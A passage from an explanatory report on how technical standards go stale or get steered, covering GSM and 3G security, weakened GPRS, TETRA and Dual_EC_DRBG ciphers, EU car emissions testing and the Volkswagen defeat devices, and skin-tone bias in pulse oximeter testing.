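3GPP recognised early that the test was out of date. Its specification *Security Principles and Objectives* (1999) set out how 3G should improve on earlier systems such as GSM. It listed those systems' weaknesses, starting with their vulnerability to attacks by false base stations. The list also included keys that travelled between networks unencrypted, encryption that did not reach far enough into the network, and the lack of any check on whether someone had altered a message in transit. The last item was that the older systems could not easily upgrade their security.

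In 3G, the network also has to prove that its challenge came from the phone's home operator. Along with the random number it sends a code, which the home operator calculates from the secret key, the random number and a counter. The SIM repeats the calculation. The phone refuses to continue if the codes differ, because the challenge did not come from the home operator, or if the counter is too old, because somebody may be replaying a past exchange. 3G also added checks on control messages, so that a false base station could no longer simply order the phone to stop encrypting.

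This fixed the weakness in 3G, but nearly all phones remained exposed because they could still use GSM where there was no 3G signal. In 2004 Ulrike Meyer and Susanne Wetzel showed that an attacker could impersonate a network to a 3G phone by exploiting the way the two systems worked together. In general, if an attacker can get a phone to fall back to 2G, the phone is only as secure as 2G.

Operators had good reasons to keep 2G running. It covered rural areas and served foreign visitors, and cheap electricity meters and alarms depended on it. From 2018, the EU also required new car models to call the emergency services automatically after a crash, using a system designed for 2G and 3G networks. Like the US radio-exposure limits of 1996, the GSM specifications had no expiry date, so somebody had to decide to end them and accept the consequences.

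More than 20 years after 3GPP published its list, phone makers let users turn off 2G but left it on by default. Google added a setting for this to Android in 2021, and Apple did the same in 2023 for iPhones in Lockdown Mode, an option for people at high risk of attack.

GSM is a clear example of freezing. 3GPP wrote a better standard within about ten years of the first GSM calls, so a committee's failure to write one explains only a small part of the freezing. The old threat model survived because the new standard was added to the old one without replacing it.

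### A cipher that stayed in phones after it was barred

GPRS, which brought mobile data to GSM networks around 2000, had its own cipher, GEA-1. Experts at ETSI designed it in 1998 and kept the design secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) later obtained the design and analysed it in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

GEA-1 uses a 64-bit key, so trying every key should take up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. Beierle and colleagues found that the cipher gave only 40 bits of security, which makes the attack about 17 million (2²⁴) times easier than the key length suggests. They also tested random ciphers of the same general type and found none nearly as weak. Beierle compared the odds of such a weakness arising by accident to those of getting all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row.

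ETSI replied that it had followed export rules, which limited how strong GEA-1 could be, and did not deny that the weakness was deliberate. One design requirement was that manufacturers could export the cipher under the restrictions of the time. Those restrictions loosened within a few years of GEA-1's introduction, so the reason for the cipher disappeared.

In 2013 the mobile standards barred phones from supporting GEA-1, but Beierle and colleagues found it in several phones released as late as 2018. Manufacturers probably kept it because they reused old software in their radio chips, and removing a feature takes work that no customer sees. The harm today is limited, since most apps now encrypt their own traffic. GEA-1 failed differently from GSM authentication, because the rule-makers updated the rule but for years nobody effectively checked whether new phones followed it.

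### When a government does the steering

The definition of capture so far covers steering by an industry, but in cryptography the party with the strongest interest in a weak standard is often a government that wants to intercept messages. The same three conditions apply to a government agency, though a departure from the public interest is harder to judge in an agency than in a firm, because governments also claim to act for the public, and catching criminals and spies is in the public interest. It helps to ask what the standard was for. People buy encryption to keep messages private, so a hidden weakness defeats its purpose even if it also helps catch criminals.

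Governments can disagree about how strong a standard's encryption should be. In 2014 the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* interviewed people who had worked on GSM's call encryption in the 1980s. They recalled that the British had pushed for a weaker cipher, while West Germany, which bordered the Eastern bloc, wanted a strong one. The result was a 64-bit key in which ten bits were always zero, making it 1,024 times easier to guess than a full 64-bit key. The interviewees were recalling events from about 30 years earlier, but their account is consistent with this design.

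Governments influenced GEA-1 through public export law, which ETSI obeyed. That looks more like regulation than capture. Manufacturers benefited because they could sell the same equipment abroad, but the governments' rules caused the weakness. The objectionable part was the secrecy. Customers could have read the export rules but had no way of knowing that a 64-bit cipher gave them 40 bits of protection.

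The same problem was more serious in TETRA, a radio standard that ETSI published in 1995 for police, emergency services and operators of infrastructure such as railways and power grids. Its several ciphers include TEA2, for European police and emergency services, and TEA1, for wider commercial use and easier export. Manufacturers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see either.

In 2023 Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue published *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, an analysis of TETRA ciphers they had extracted from a radio. They found that TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about 4 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. The researchers called this a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that national security agencies had helped to specify TETRA's security and that export controls had determined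 the strength of the encryption.

By ETSI's account, security agencies took part in the drafting, and the weakness suited agencies that wanted to listen to foreign radio traffic. This is a stronger case for government capture than GEA-1, though it is unclear who proposed the reduction or whether the agencies went beyond what export law required. Those who lost out included European infrastructure operators who had bought TEA1 radios. In November 2023 ETSI decided to publish the ciphers so that outsiders could check them.

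The best evidence that a government agency steered a standard concerns Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The method uses two constants, and whoever chose them could have known a secret relationship between them that makes the output predictable. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government communications, supplied the constants.

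The method entered an ISO/IEC standard in 2005 and one from the US standards agency NIST in 2006. At a conference in 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how the constants could hide a backdoor, but they could not prove that anyone held the secret needed to use it. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and eventually become its only editor. NIST then advised against using the method, and in April 2014 it announced that it would remove the method from its standard.

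Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where a constant came from. A member of the drafting group replied that the NSA had rejected generating it in a way that others could check. The emails therefore show the NSA refusing a specific change that would have removed the risk. The cigarette record lacks this kind of evidence, since the memo about Marlboro's tar reading shows only what Philip Morris wanted. All three conditions seem to hold here, with the NSA in the place of the industry.

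Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security firm RSA had received $10 million from the NSA under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. If the report is right, RSA profited from the standard and helped spread it, but it did not steer the committee.

Others could exploit the weakness too, though the NSA may have assumed that only it could. In 2015 Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into its firewalls. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway then found that in 2012 an intruder had replaced Juniper's constant for Dual_EC_DRBG with a different one, which probably let the intruder read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

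NIST had accepted the method partly because the NSA employed far more cryptographers than NIST did, much as ISO's tobacco committee had relied on industry chemists. In 2014 an expert panel that reviewed the affair advised NIST to hire more cryptographers. The panel said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice, but had to be able to assess it independently and reject it when necessary.

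## Emissions testing: a fixed test and cars designed to pass it

Unlike GSM's designers, who had to guess what attackers would do, European carmakers knew what the emissions laboratory would do, because the rules fixed the car's speed for every second of the test. For about 25 years, that test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). In its last years, new cars' carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions on the road were over a third higher than their official figures.

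Carmakers contributed to that figure and the related diesel scandal in several ways. They used leeway the test allowed, and some cheated. The industry also helped shape the rules meant to fix the test, which is the only one of these actions that can amount to capture.

### A 20-minute drive on rollers

The NEDC took place entirely in a laboratory. The car stood on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, while a professional driver followed a schedule of speeds and instruments analysed the exhaust. The schedule took 1,180 seconds and covered about 11 kilometres. The first 780 seconds imitated city traffic. The driver completed the same stop-and-start pattern four times, never exceeding 50 km/h, and took 26 seconds to reach that speed from standstill. Few people accelerate that slowly on a real street. The last 400 seconds imitated faster roads and included ten seconds at 120 km/h.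 The average speed over the whole test was about 34 km/h.

The city part of the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) dates from 1970 and the faster part from around 1990, and both served to compare pollutants from the cars of the time. A fixed schedule makes comparison easy, but engineers also know in advance which driving conditions the test covers. An engine behaves differently at each combination of speed and load, and the NEDC's gentle accelerations used only a small range of these. A manufacturer could tune the engine for that range, and worse performance elsewhere would not affect the test result.

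Testers could also modify the car itself. Before the laboratory run, they let a car roll to a stop and recorded how quickly it slowed, to work out how much air and tyre resistance to set on the dynamometer. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) lists tricks described in press and industry accounts: taping over the seams in the bodywork, taking off side mirrors and roof racks, over-inflating the tyres, and removing optional equipment to save weight. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, and the carmakers paid the companies that ran the tests.

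The laboratory test was designed to compare exhaust pollutants, and for years little money depended on its CO2 result. In 2007 the EU announced a CO2 standard based on that result, and in 2009 it passed the standard into law. Each manufacturer's new cars had to average 130 grams per kilometre by 2015, with an adjustment for weight. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, calculates that a manufacturer still at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed €1,280 for every car it sold, when the average car cost €22,250. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to the CO2 result.

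### How much of the improvement was real

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, has published reports comparing laboratory and road results since 2012. The latest, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), defines the gap as the percentage by which a car's road emissions exceed its official value. Its longest data series comes from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. In that series, the gap rose from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* reported the ICCT's estimate at the time, which was higher, at 42 per cent. The older estimate drew on more company cars, which usually have larger gaps.

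Reynaert and Sallee found the same pattern in fuel-card records from 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars. The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was around 12 per cent for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55 per cent for models released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to under 4 for 2014 models. On-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models.

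The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption could also have widened because traffic got worse or people drove economical cars more carelessly. To test whether carmakers were designing to the test, Reynaert and Sallee compared cars of different ages driven in the same month, and allowed for the model, the fuel and each driver's annual distance. In every version of the analysis, the gap for 2014 models was 34 to 46 percentage points larger than for the earliest cars. The gap also grew when measured in litres, so the percentage did not rise merely because official consumption figures fell. The rise began when the EU announced its standard, which is consistent with carmakers designing to the test. They conclude that about 65 per cent of the measured gains in fuel economy after that were false.

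Reynaert reached a similar result from sales data for the whole EU market up to 2011. Official emissions fell by 14 per cent after the announcement. Using the Dutch road data, he estimated that 30 per cent of the extra technical progress was real and 70 per cent was gaming. When he simulated the standard's effect on its own, actual emissions fell by 5 per cent, compared with a target of 18 per cent.

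None of this shows how much of the gap came from taped seams and how much from engine tuning. Transport & Environment, which has long campaigned for stricter rules, attributed 5 percentage points of the gap to test flexibilities in 2002, 15 in 2010 and 24 in 2014. It attributed another 3 points to technology that works better in the test than on the road, and about 8 to equipment that testers left switched off, such as air conditioning. The group's breakdown is still plausible, because the flexibilities cost almost nothing to use.

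The gap grew for all ten car brands that Reynaert and Sallee compared, so the problem was not limited to a few dishonest firms. Customers may have had less reason to object than one would expect. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming made compliance cheaper, and buyers gained more from the lower car prices than they lost by choosing cars on false figures. The harm was to the climate. The ICCT found that the gap had grown much less in the United States, where the regulator retests some models itself and adjusts the fuel figures it gives to consumers. Even laboratory results can therefore stay fairly close to results on the road if somebody independent checks them.

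### Cars that recognised the test

A defeat device is a part or piece of software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls in normal use. US and EU law ban such devices, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. American regulators had dealt with several cases before Volkswagen. In 1995 General Motors agreed to recall about 470,000 Cadillacs. Their engines ran on a richer, dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and the official test took place with it off.

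In the much larger 1998 case, Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo settled with the US government over about 1.3 million heavy diesel engines, mostly for trucks. They paid $83.4 million in civil penalties and agreed to spend far more on cleaner engines, bringing the total to over $1 billion. The official test lasted about 20 minutes and kept changing the engine's speed and load. When a truck cruised steadily on a highway, the engine's software altered the fuel injection timing. This saved fuel but raised emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, to as much as three times the permitted level. The engines could therefore pass the official test, and only measurements under highway conditions revealed the problem.

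The 1998 settlement also indirectly helped expose Volkswagen. It required the engine makers to pay for research into measuring emissions from moving trucks, and West Virginia University did some of that work. In 2013 the ICCT hired the university's researchers to measure three diesel cars on American roads. The ICCT hoped to show that diesels could be clean under the strict US limits, so that Europe could demand the same.

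On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Yet the Volkswagens passed tests in the laboratory of California's air regulator. The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators found that emissions were still too high and threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer.

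About 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to European Sources Online. *EU parliament urges new checks to stop emissions cheating* (2017) reports that the software was in 11 million engines worldwide. Volkswagen agreed to two large US settlements in 2016, the first worth up to $14.7 billion. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties.

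European authorities found none of this, though most of the cars were in Europe. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that no EU or national authority had searched for defeat devices before September 2015. Officials had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, but they attributed the gap to the unrealistic NEDC test and the way carmakers tuned their engines for it. The weak test therefore gave dishonest firms some protection from suspicion, because it could explain almost any bad reading on the road without any cheating.

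The inquiry also found engines that were hard to classify as either tuned or fraudulent. Some manufacturers weakened the emission controls outside a "thermal window", a range of air temperatures close to the one in the laboratory. Others did so after the engine had run for about as long as the test lasted. Manufacturers said that weakening the controls at certain temperatures protected the engine, a reason the law allows, but in the inquiry's view technical limits rarely justified doing so. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that one such Volkswagen design, which controlled emissions fully only between 15 and 33 °C, was a defeat device. The court added that manufacturers cannot rely on the exception for engine protection if the device would operate for most of the year.

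### Who shaped the repair

Carmakers' home governments did much of the work of shaping these rules. The CO2 standard is an early example, because it let heavier cars emit more:

permitted grams per kilometre = 130 + 0.046 × (weight in kilograms − 1,370)

Under this formula, a 1,650-kilogram sport utility vehicle could emit about 143 grams and a 1,250-kilogram compact car about 124. According to press reports that Reynaert cites, Germany, whose manufacturers built heavier cars, lobbied for a steep adjustment for weight, while France and Italy wanted none. In Reynaert's simulation, a flat target would have cut actual emissions by 11 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the compromise, because carmakers would have sold more economical models and relied less on gaming.

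The dispute over NOx was about the test itself. The Euro 6 standard limits diesel cars to 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. When legislators agreed on that limit in 2007, they also told the European Commission to keep the test under review and revise it if it no longer reflected real driving. In January 2011, the Commission set up a working group to design a test on public roads, using a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) mounted on the back of the car. The Commission's research centre had concluded two months earlier that such equipment was good enough. The test was supposed to be ready for Euro 6 in 2014, but binding limits on the road applied only from September 2017, and then only to new models.

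Over half the working group's participants came from carmakers and related companies. The Parliament's inquiry found that industry representatives "constantly delayed" the group by reopening questions it had already settled. It concluded that technical difficulty only partly explained the time taken, and that lobbying and pressure from the industry after the 2008 financial crisis also contributed. Most member states sent no one to the group, which gave the industry even more influence. The inquiry also thought that the Commission had relied on industry experts because it had too few of its own, just as NIST had relied on the NSA's cryptographers.

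In October 2015, a few weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke, a committee of national officials decided how strictly to apply the limit in road tests. It endorsed a "conformity factor", a multiplier for the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The first factor was 2.1, so a car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road and pass. A later factor of 1.5 would reduce this to 120 milligrams.

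The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) justified the factors as giving manufacturers time to adapt and allowing for errors in the portable equipment. The second reason has some merit. If a device can read 20 per cent too high, a car that emits exactly the limit of 80 milligrams may show 96 and, without a margin, fail unfairly. But a margin also helps cars that exceed the limit. With a factor of 2.1, a car accurately measured at 160 milligrams passes. The inquiry noted that independent tests had found Euro 6 cars already achieving factors well below 1.5, some of them below 1. It concluded that the factors reflected demands for leniency from carmakers and governments as well as measurement error.

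The factors meet two of the three conditions for capture, because they departed from the purpose of a law that set a specific limit and they benefited manufacturers with weaker emission controls. The industry's part in causing this is less certain. According to the inquiry, eleven governments opposed a stricter proposal from the Commission, and they had their own interest in protecting car factory jobs. The evidence that the industry steered the process is stronger for the delay, because the minutes record who kept reopening settled questions. But the inquiry was a political body, and it complained that the Commission had not kept complete minutes.

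### The factors in court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which restrict traffic to reduce air pollution, challenged the factors by which the Commission had multiplied the NOx limit. The General Court of the European Union ruled in their favor in December 2018, holding that the limit was an essential element of the law that Parliament and the member states had passed (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The Commission could decide how to test cars, but it could not change the limit. The court added that even if technical problems justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the Euro 6 limit.

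The court nevertheless let the factors stand for up to 12 months after any appeal, to avoid legal uncertainty for carmakers and their customers. The European Commission responded by proposing to change the law. The Council of the European Union (2020) recorded that Parliament wanted to end the factors by 30 September 2022, and the two institutions had not reached agreement by then.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. The carmakers' European association, ACEA, joined the case, according to its law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2022). In January 2022 the higher court overturned the judgment without deciding whether the Commission could multiply the limit. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that the cities had no right to sue because the rule did not directly affect their legal position. The cities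 had argued that EU law stopped them from banning cars that had passed the test, but the court replied that the law governs the approval and sale of new cars and does not prevent a city from restricting where people may drive them.

The cities lost the case but kept the power they had wanted to protect. It remains unsettled whether the Commission may relax a legal limit through a test procedure. The Dutch cigarette case similarly ended with a ruling on who could challenge the test. Meanwhile, the Commission had been lowering the factors. The 2016 regulation required it to review the final factor every year, and DieselNet's *EU* describes the later steps.

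| Stage | Factor | NOx allowed on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| First on-road limits, from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Final factor in the 2016 regulation, replaced before it applied | 1.5 | 120 |
| Revised final factor, from 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Euro 6e, from 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

### What the on-road test repaired

The on-road test takes 90 to 120 minutes and includes city, country and motorway driving. Traffic, weather and hills vary from one trip to the next, so an engineer cannot prepare a car for a known sequence of speeds. This makes the test somewhat less repeatable but harder to game. The rules still limit temperature, altitude and driving style, partly to prevent anyone from forcing a pass or a failure through extreme driving. A manufacturer could still design a car to be clean only within those limits, but they cover a much wider range of driving than the NEDC did.

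The change seems to have worked well for NOx. An industry consultant said in Autovista24's *European General Court upholds complaint by cities over EU change to NOx* that by the end of 2018 the newest diesels emitted far less than 80 milligrams of NOx in on-road tests. This supports the inquiry's view that the technology was available and that manufacturers had left it out to save money. It also suggests that the generous first factor did not remove the incentive to improve, perhaps because manufacturers knew the factor would fall.

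### The CO2 gap under the new laboratory test

A car's official CO2 value still comes from a laboratory test, not the on-road one. Since 2017, laboratories have used the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Its cycle lasts 1,800 seconds and covers about 23 kilometres, with an average speed of 46.5 km/h and a top speed of 131 km/h. The rules on preparing the car are also stricter. In an amendment, the European Commission (2018) said that the test needs some tolerances but that testers should not exploit them.

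Díaz and colleagues found that the new test greatly narrowed the gap. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30 per cent against NEDC values but only about 8 per cent against WLTP values. In the same German data, the gap against WLTP values grew to about 12 per cent for 2023 cars and appeared to stabilise in 2024. Part of the early improvement may have been artificial. The EU planned to set later CO2 targets as percentage cuts from manufacturers' WLTP results, so for a few years carmakers benefited from high official figures. The Commission warned in 2018 that some firms seemed to be declaring higher values than they had measured.

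ICCT (2024) put the gap at 14.1 per cent for 2022, slightly above the ICCT's new calculation. Both figures come from a website where people choose to log their fuel, so they may not represent all drivers. A much better source is now available.

Since 2021 new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a monitor that records their total fuel use and distance travelled. Workshops read it during servicing, and since 2023 inspectors have read it at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. The readings can be used to compare a car's CO2 emissions on the road with its official value. A petrol car that averages 6 litres per 100 kilometres emits about 6 × 22.78 = 137 grams of CO2 per kilometre. If its official value is 115 grams, the gap between the two is (137 − 115) ÷ 115, or 19 per cent of the official value.

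The European Commission published its first results in *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* gives the gap between WLTP and real-world fuel consumption as 23.7 per cent for petrol cars and 18.1 per cent for diesels. Díaz and colleagues used a larger dataset, from about 8 million cars, and weighted it to match the cars sold.

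| Gap between road and official CO2, by year of registration | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that do not plug in | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids | 265% | 323% | 401% |

The monitors show a larger gap than the drivers' logs, probably because the monitor data include more company cars. If so, the logs understated the gap for new cars as a whole. The 2023 figure is less certain than the earlier ones, because it covers only 13 per cent of that year's new combustion-engine cars, and without the weighting the gap would be nearly 23 per cent. Manufacturers collect and send the data, and they have to demonstrate that the monitors are accurate. The readings that national inspectors collect would provide a check, but nobody had published them as of June 2026.

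### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or its engine, so its official emissions depend on the utility factor, the share of driving that the test procedure assumes is electric. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on its engine. If the rules assume 85 per cent electric driving, its official value is 0.15 × 160 = 24 grams. If its owner rarely charges it and drives only 25 per cent of the distance on electricity, it emits 0.75 × 160 = 120 grams, five times the official value. Díaz and colleagues found about the same ratio on average for 2023.

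The example also shows how the percentage gap between official and real emissions can grow without any change in how the car is driven. The rules assume more electric driving for a car with a longer electric range. If a bigger battery raises the assumed share to 90 per cent but the owner's habits stay the same, the official value falls to 16 grams and the gap grows from 400 to 650 per cent, though the car emits no more than before. The percentages therefore overstate how much worse plug-in hybrids have become, but they do measure how far the official value is from real emissions. A manufacturer can get a low official value here without special tyres or hidden software because the rules themselves assume more electric driving than the owner does.

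The distortion affects the climate targets. From 2018 to 2023 the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Excluding zero-emission cars, which are mostly battery-electric, the official figure still fell by 16 per cent but the road estimate fell by only 1 per cent. Nearly all the real reduction therefore came from zero-emission cars.

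The EU has begun to correct the assumed share of electric driving. The formula for the utility factor contains a reference distance, and raising it lowers that share for a given battery. ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) sets out an increase from 800 kilometres to 2,200 and then to 4,260. The first increase took effect for new models in 2025, and the second will in 2027. The ICCT's monitor data only cover cars registered up to 2023, so they cannot show how well the first correction worked. Peter Mock, who heads the ICCT in Europe, told electrive (*ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids*, 2026) that official values would remain too low even after that correction.

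The law also requires the Commission to assess, by the end of 2026, a broader mechanism that would use monitor data to adjust each manufacturer's CO2 performance from 2030. A manufacturer whose gap grew would have to make up the difference, so it would no longer gain from designing to the test. The ICCT wants the adjustments to start in 2027.

Carmakers want the EU to drop the corrections for plug-in hybrids, according to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. In June 2026 electrive reported that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. The Euro 7 standard, which applies to new models from 29 November 2026, requires cars to send their monitor readings wirelessly to the manufacturer. From 2027 the Commission should therefore learn of a growing gap much sooner, even if it can no longer correct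 for it.

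## Medical devices: tests that assume a particular patient

The designers of the old driving cycle assumed a gentler driver than most cars have, and designers of medical device tests can make a similar mistake by assuming too narrow a range of patients. Manufacturers tested pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a person's blood, on small groups of healthy volunteers, only a few of whom had to have dark skin. Laboratories tested artificial hips as if surgeons always implanted them at a good angle. Patients were harmed where real use differed from the tests, but nobody has shown that manufacturers made either test narrow on purpose.

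### Recognised standards and clearance by likeness

Since 1997, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally recognise all or part of a standard for medical devices. The agency keeps a public list of the standards it recognises. A manufacturer can declare that its device conforms to one of them, which usually reduces the test data it has to submit. The manufacturer may use another method instead, but it has to justify the choice.

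Most moderate-risk devices that need FDA review reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA often accepts laboratory tests as proof, without a trial in patients.

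The predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k), so a new device can be the latest in a chain of comparisons that starts with a product sold before Congress created the system in 1976. Nobody had systematically assessed those early products. In a 2011 report commissioned by the FDA, the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, mainly criticized the route because comparing a device with a predicate cannot show that the device is safe and effective if nobody has shown this for the predicate. It advised the FDA to replace the route rather than repair it, but did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe.

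Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency did not want to eliminate 510(k) but was open to improving it. The manufacturers' association AdvaMed objected that the proposal would replace a working system with an untried one. Defenders of 510(k) could cite Ralph Hall of the University of Minnesota, who had found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of 510(k) submissions led to a recall of the most serious kind. But Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen found that 80 of the 113 high-risk recalls they examined from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k).

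Both findings can be true, because the FDA clears thousands of devices this way each year. Neither is much evidence about harm that is hard to see, because a recall happens only after somebody notices a pattern, and an oximeter that reads too high appears to work normally.

The FDA kept the 510(k) route. In 2018 it said that almost a fifth of clearances through this route relied on a predicate more than ten years old. Guidance on choosing better predicates, and on the evidence needed for implants, was still "under construction" in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

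### How an average hides two people

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip. The ratio of red to infrared light that blood absorbs depends on how much oxygen it carries. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light and can distort the estimate, especially if the manufacturer calibrated the device mainly on people with light skin.

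To test an oximeter, a laboratory gives healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls to about 70 per cent. Along the way, staff take blood from an artery, measure its saturation directly and compare the result with the oximeter's reading. Both the ISO standard for oximeters, ISO 80601-2-61, and the guidance that the FDA issued in 2013 turn these comparisons into a single number, the accuracy root mean square or Arms:

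Arms = √(sum of (oximeter reading − blood measurement)² ÷ number of comparisons)

Suppose ten volunteers each provide the same number of comparisons, and the oximeter is wrong by 1 percentage point for eight of them and by 5 points for the other two. The average squared error is (8 × 1 + 2 × 25) ÷ 10 = 5.8, and its square root is about 2.4, which is within both the 2017 ISO limit of 4 and the FDA's limit of 3. If the laboratory had tested only the two people with large errors, the result would have been 5, and the oximeter would have failed both limits. In the group of ten, the error for those two would have to exceed 6.4 points to break the FDA's limit and 8.7 points to break ISO's.

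Squaring also removes the direction of the error. A reading 5 points too low may lead a nurse to give oxygen the patient does not need. A reading 5 points too high can make a patient at a dangerous 88 per cent appear to be at 93, and the nurse may do nothing.

The 2013 guidance recommended at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15 per cent of the group if that was more. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a report by a *Lancet Global Health* commission, points out that the guidance never defined dark skin and that two people are too few to reveal a difference.

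Published accounts disagree about what the 2017 ISO standard required. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) says the standard required testing on only ten people and had no rule on skin tone. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* says at least two of the ten had to have dark skin, though this may be a confusion with the FDA's guidance. On either account, a manufacturer did not have to show that its oximeter worked equally well on dark and light skin.

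### What hospital patients' blood showed

Evidence of the problem predates both documents. In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin found that large oximeter errors were more than twice as common in Black intensive-care patients as in White ones. In 2005 Philip Bickler and colleagues found in laboratory tests that skin pigment affected oximeter accuracy at low oxygen saturation.

In December 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan published the finding that finally prompted regulators to act. They used hospital records from adults receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital between January and July 2020 and from intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They paired each oximeter reading with a direct blood measurement taken within ten minutes. For readings between 92 and 96 per cent, which would reassure most clinicians, they counted how often the patient's true saturation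 was below 88 per cent.

| Group | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 measurements (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Oximeters therefore missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients. Poor circulation can also disturb the readings, but adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the heart and circulation hardly changed them. The design had two weaknesses. The records gave race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour, and a very sick patient's saturation can change within ten minutes.

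Martin and colleagues avoided both problems. They measured the skin colour of 903 intensive-care patients in England with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records reflected light, and had staff take blood immediately after each oximeter reading. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to Covid patients to use at home. On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

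The home scheme told patients to seek help when the reading fell to 94 per cent or below, and even a small shift like this can move many readings across that threshold. When true saturation was 92 per cent or lower, the oximeters still read above 94 in 1.2 to 26.9 per cent of measurements on light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 per cent on dark skin, depending on the model. The patients measured were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home.

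Not every oximeter has this problem. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports laboratory tests of 34 models, 11 of which read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the whole range. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of a single device and found only one statistically significant difference between dark and light skin, of 0.28 points. Cheap fingertip models seem to do worse. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, nine of the 11 performed worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Manufacturers could evidently make oximeters that worked about equally well on dark and light skin, but the old test did not require them to.

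The test may have larger omissions than skin colour. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* reports no clear evidence of skin-tone bias in three devices, but all three overestimated oxygen saturation more in older patients and in those with low saturation. Testers can lower healthy volunteers' saturation for a few minutes, but these volunteers do not have the circulation of a critically ill patient.

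### Two new tests that disagree

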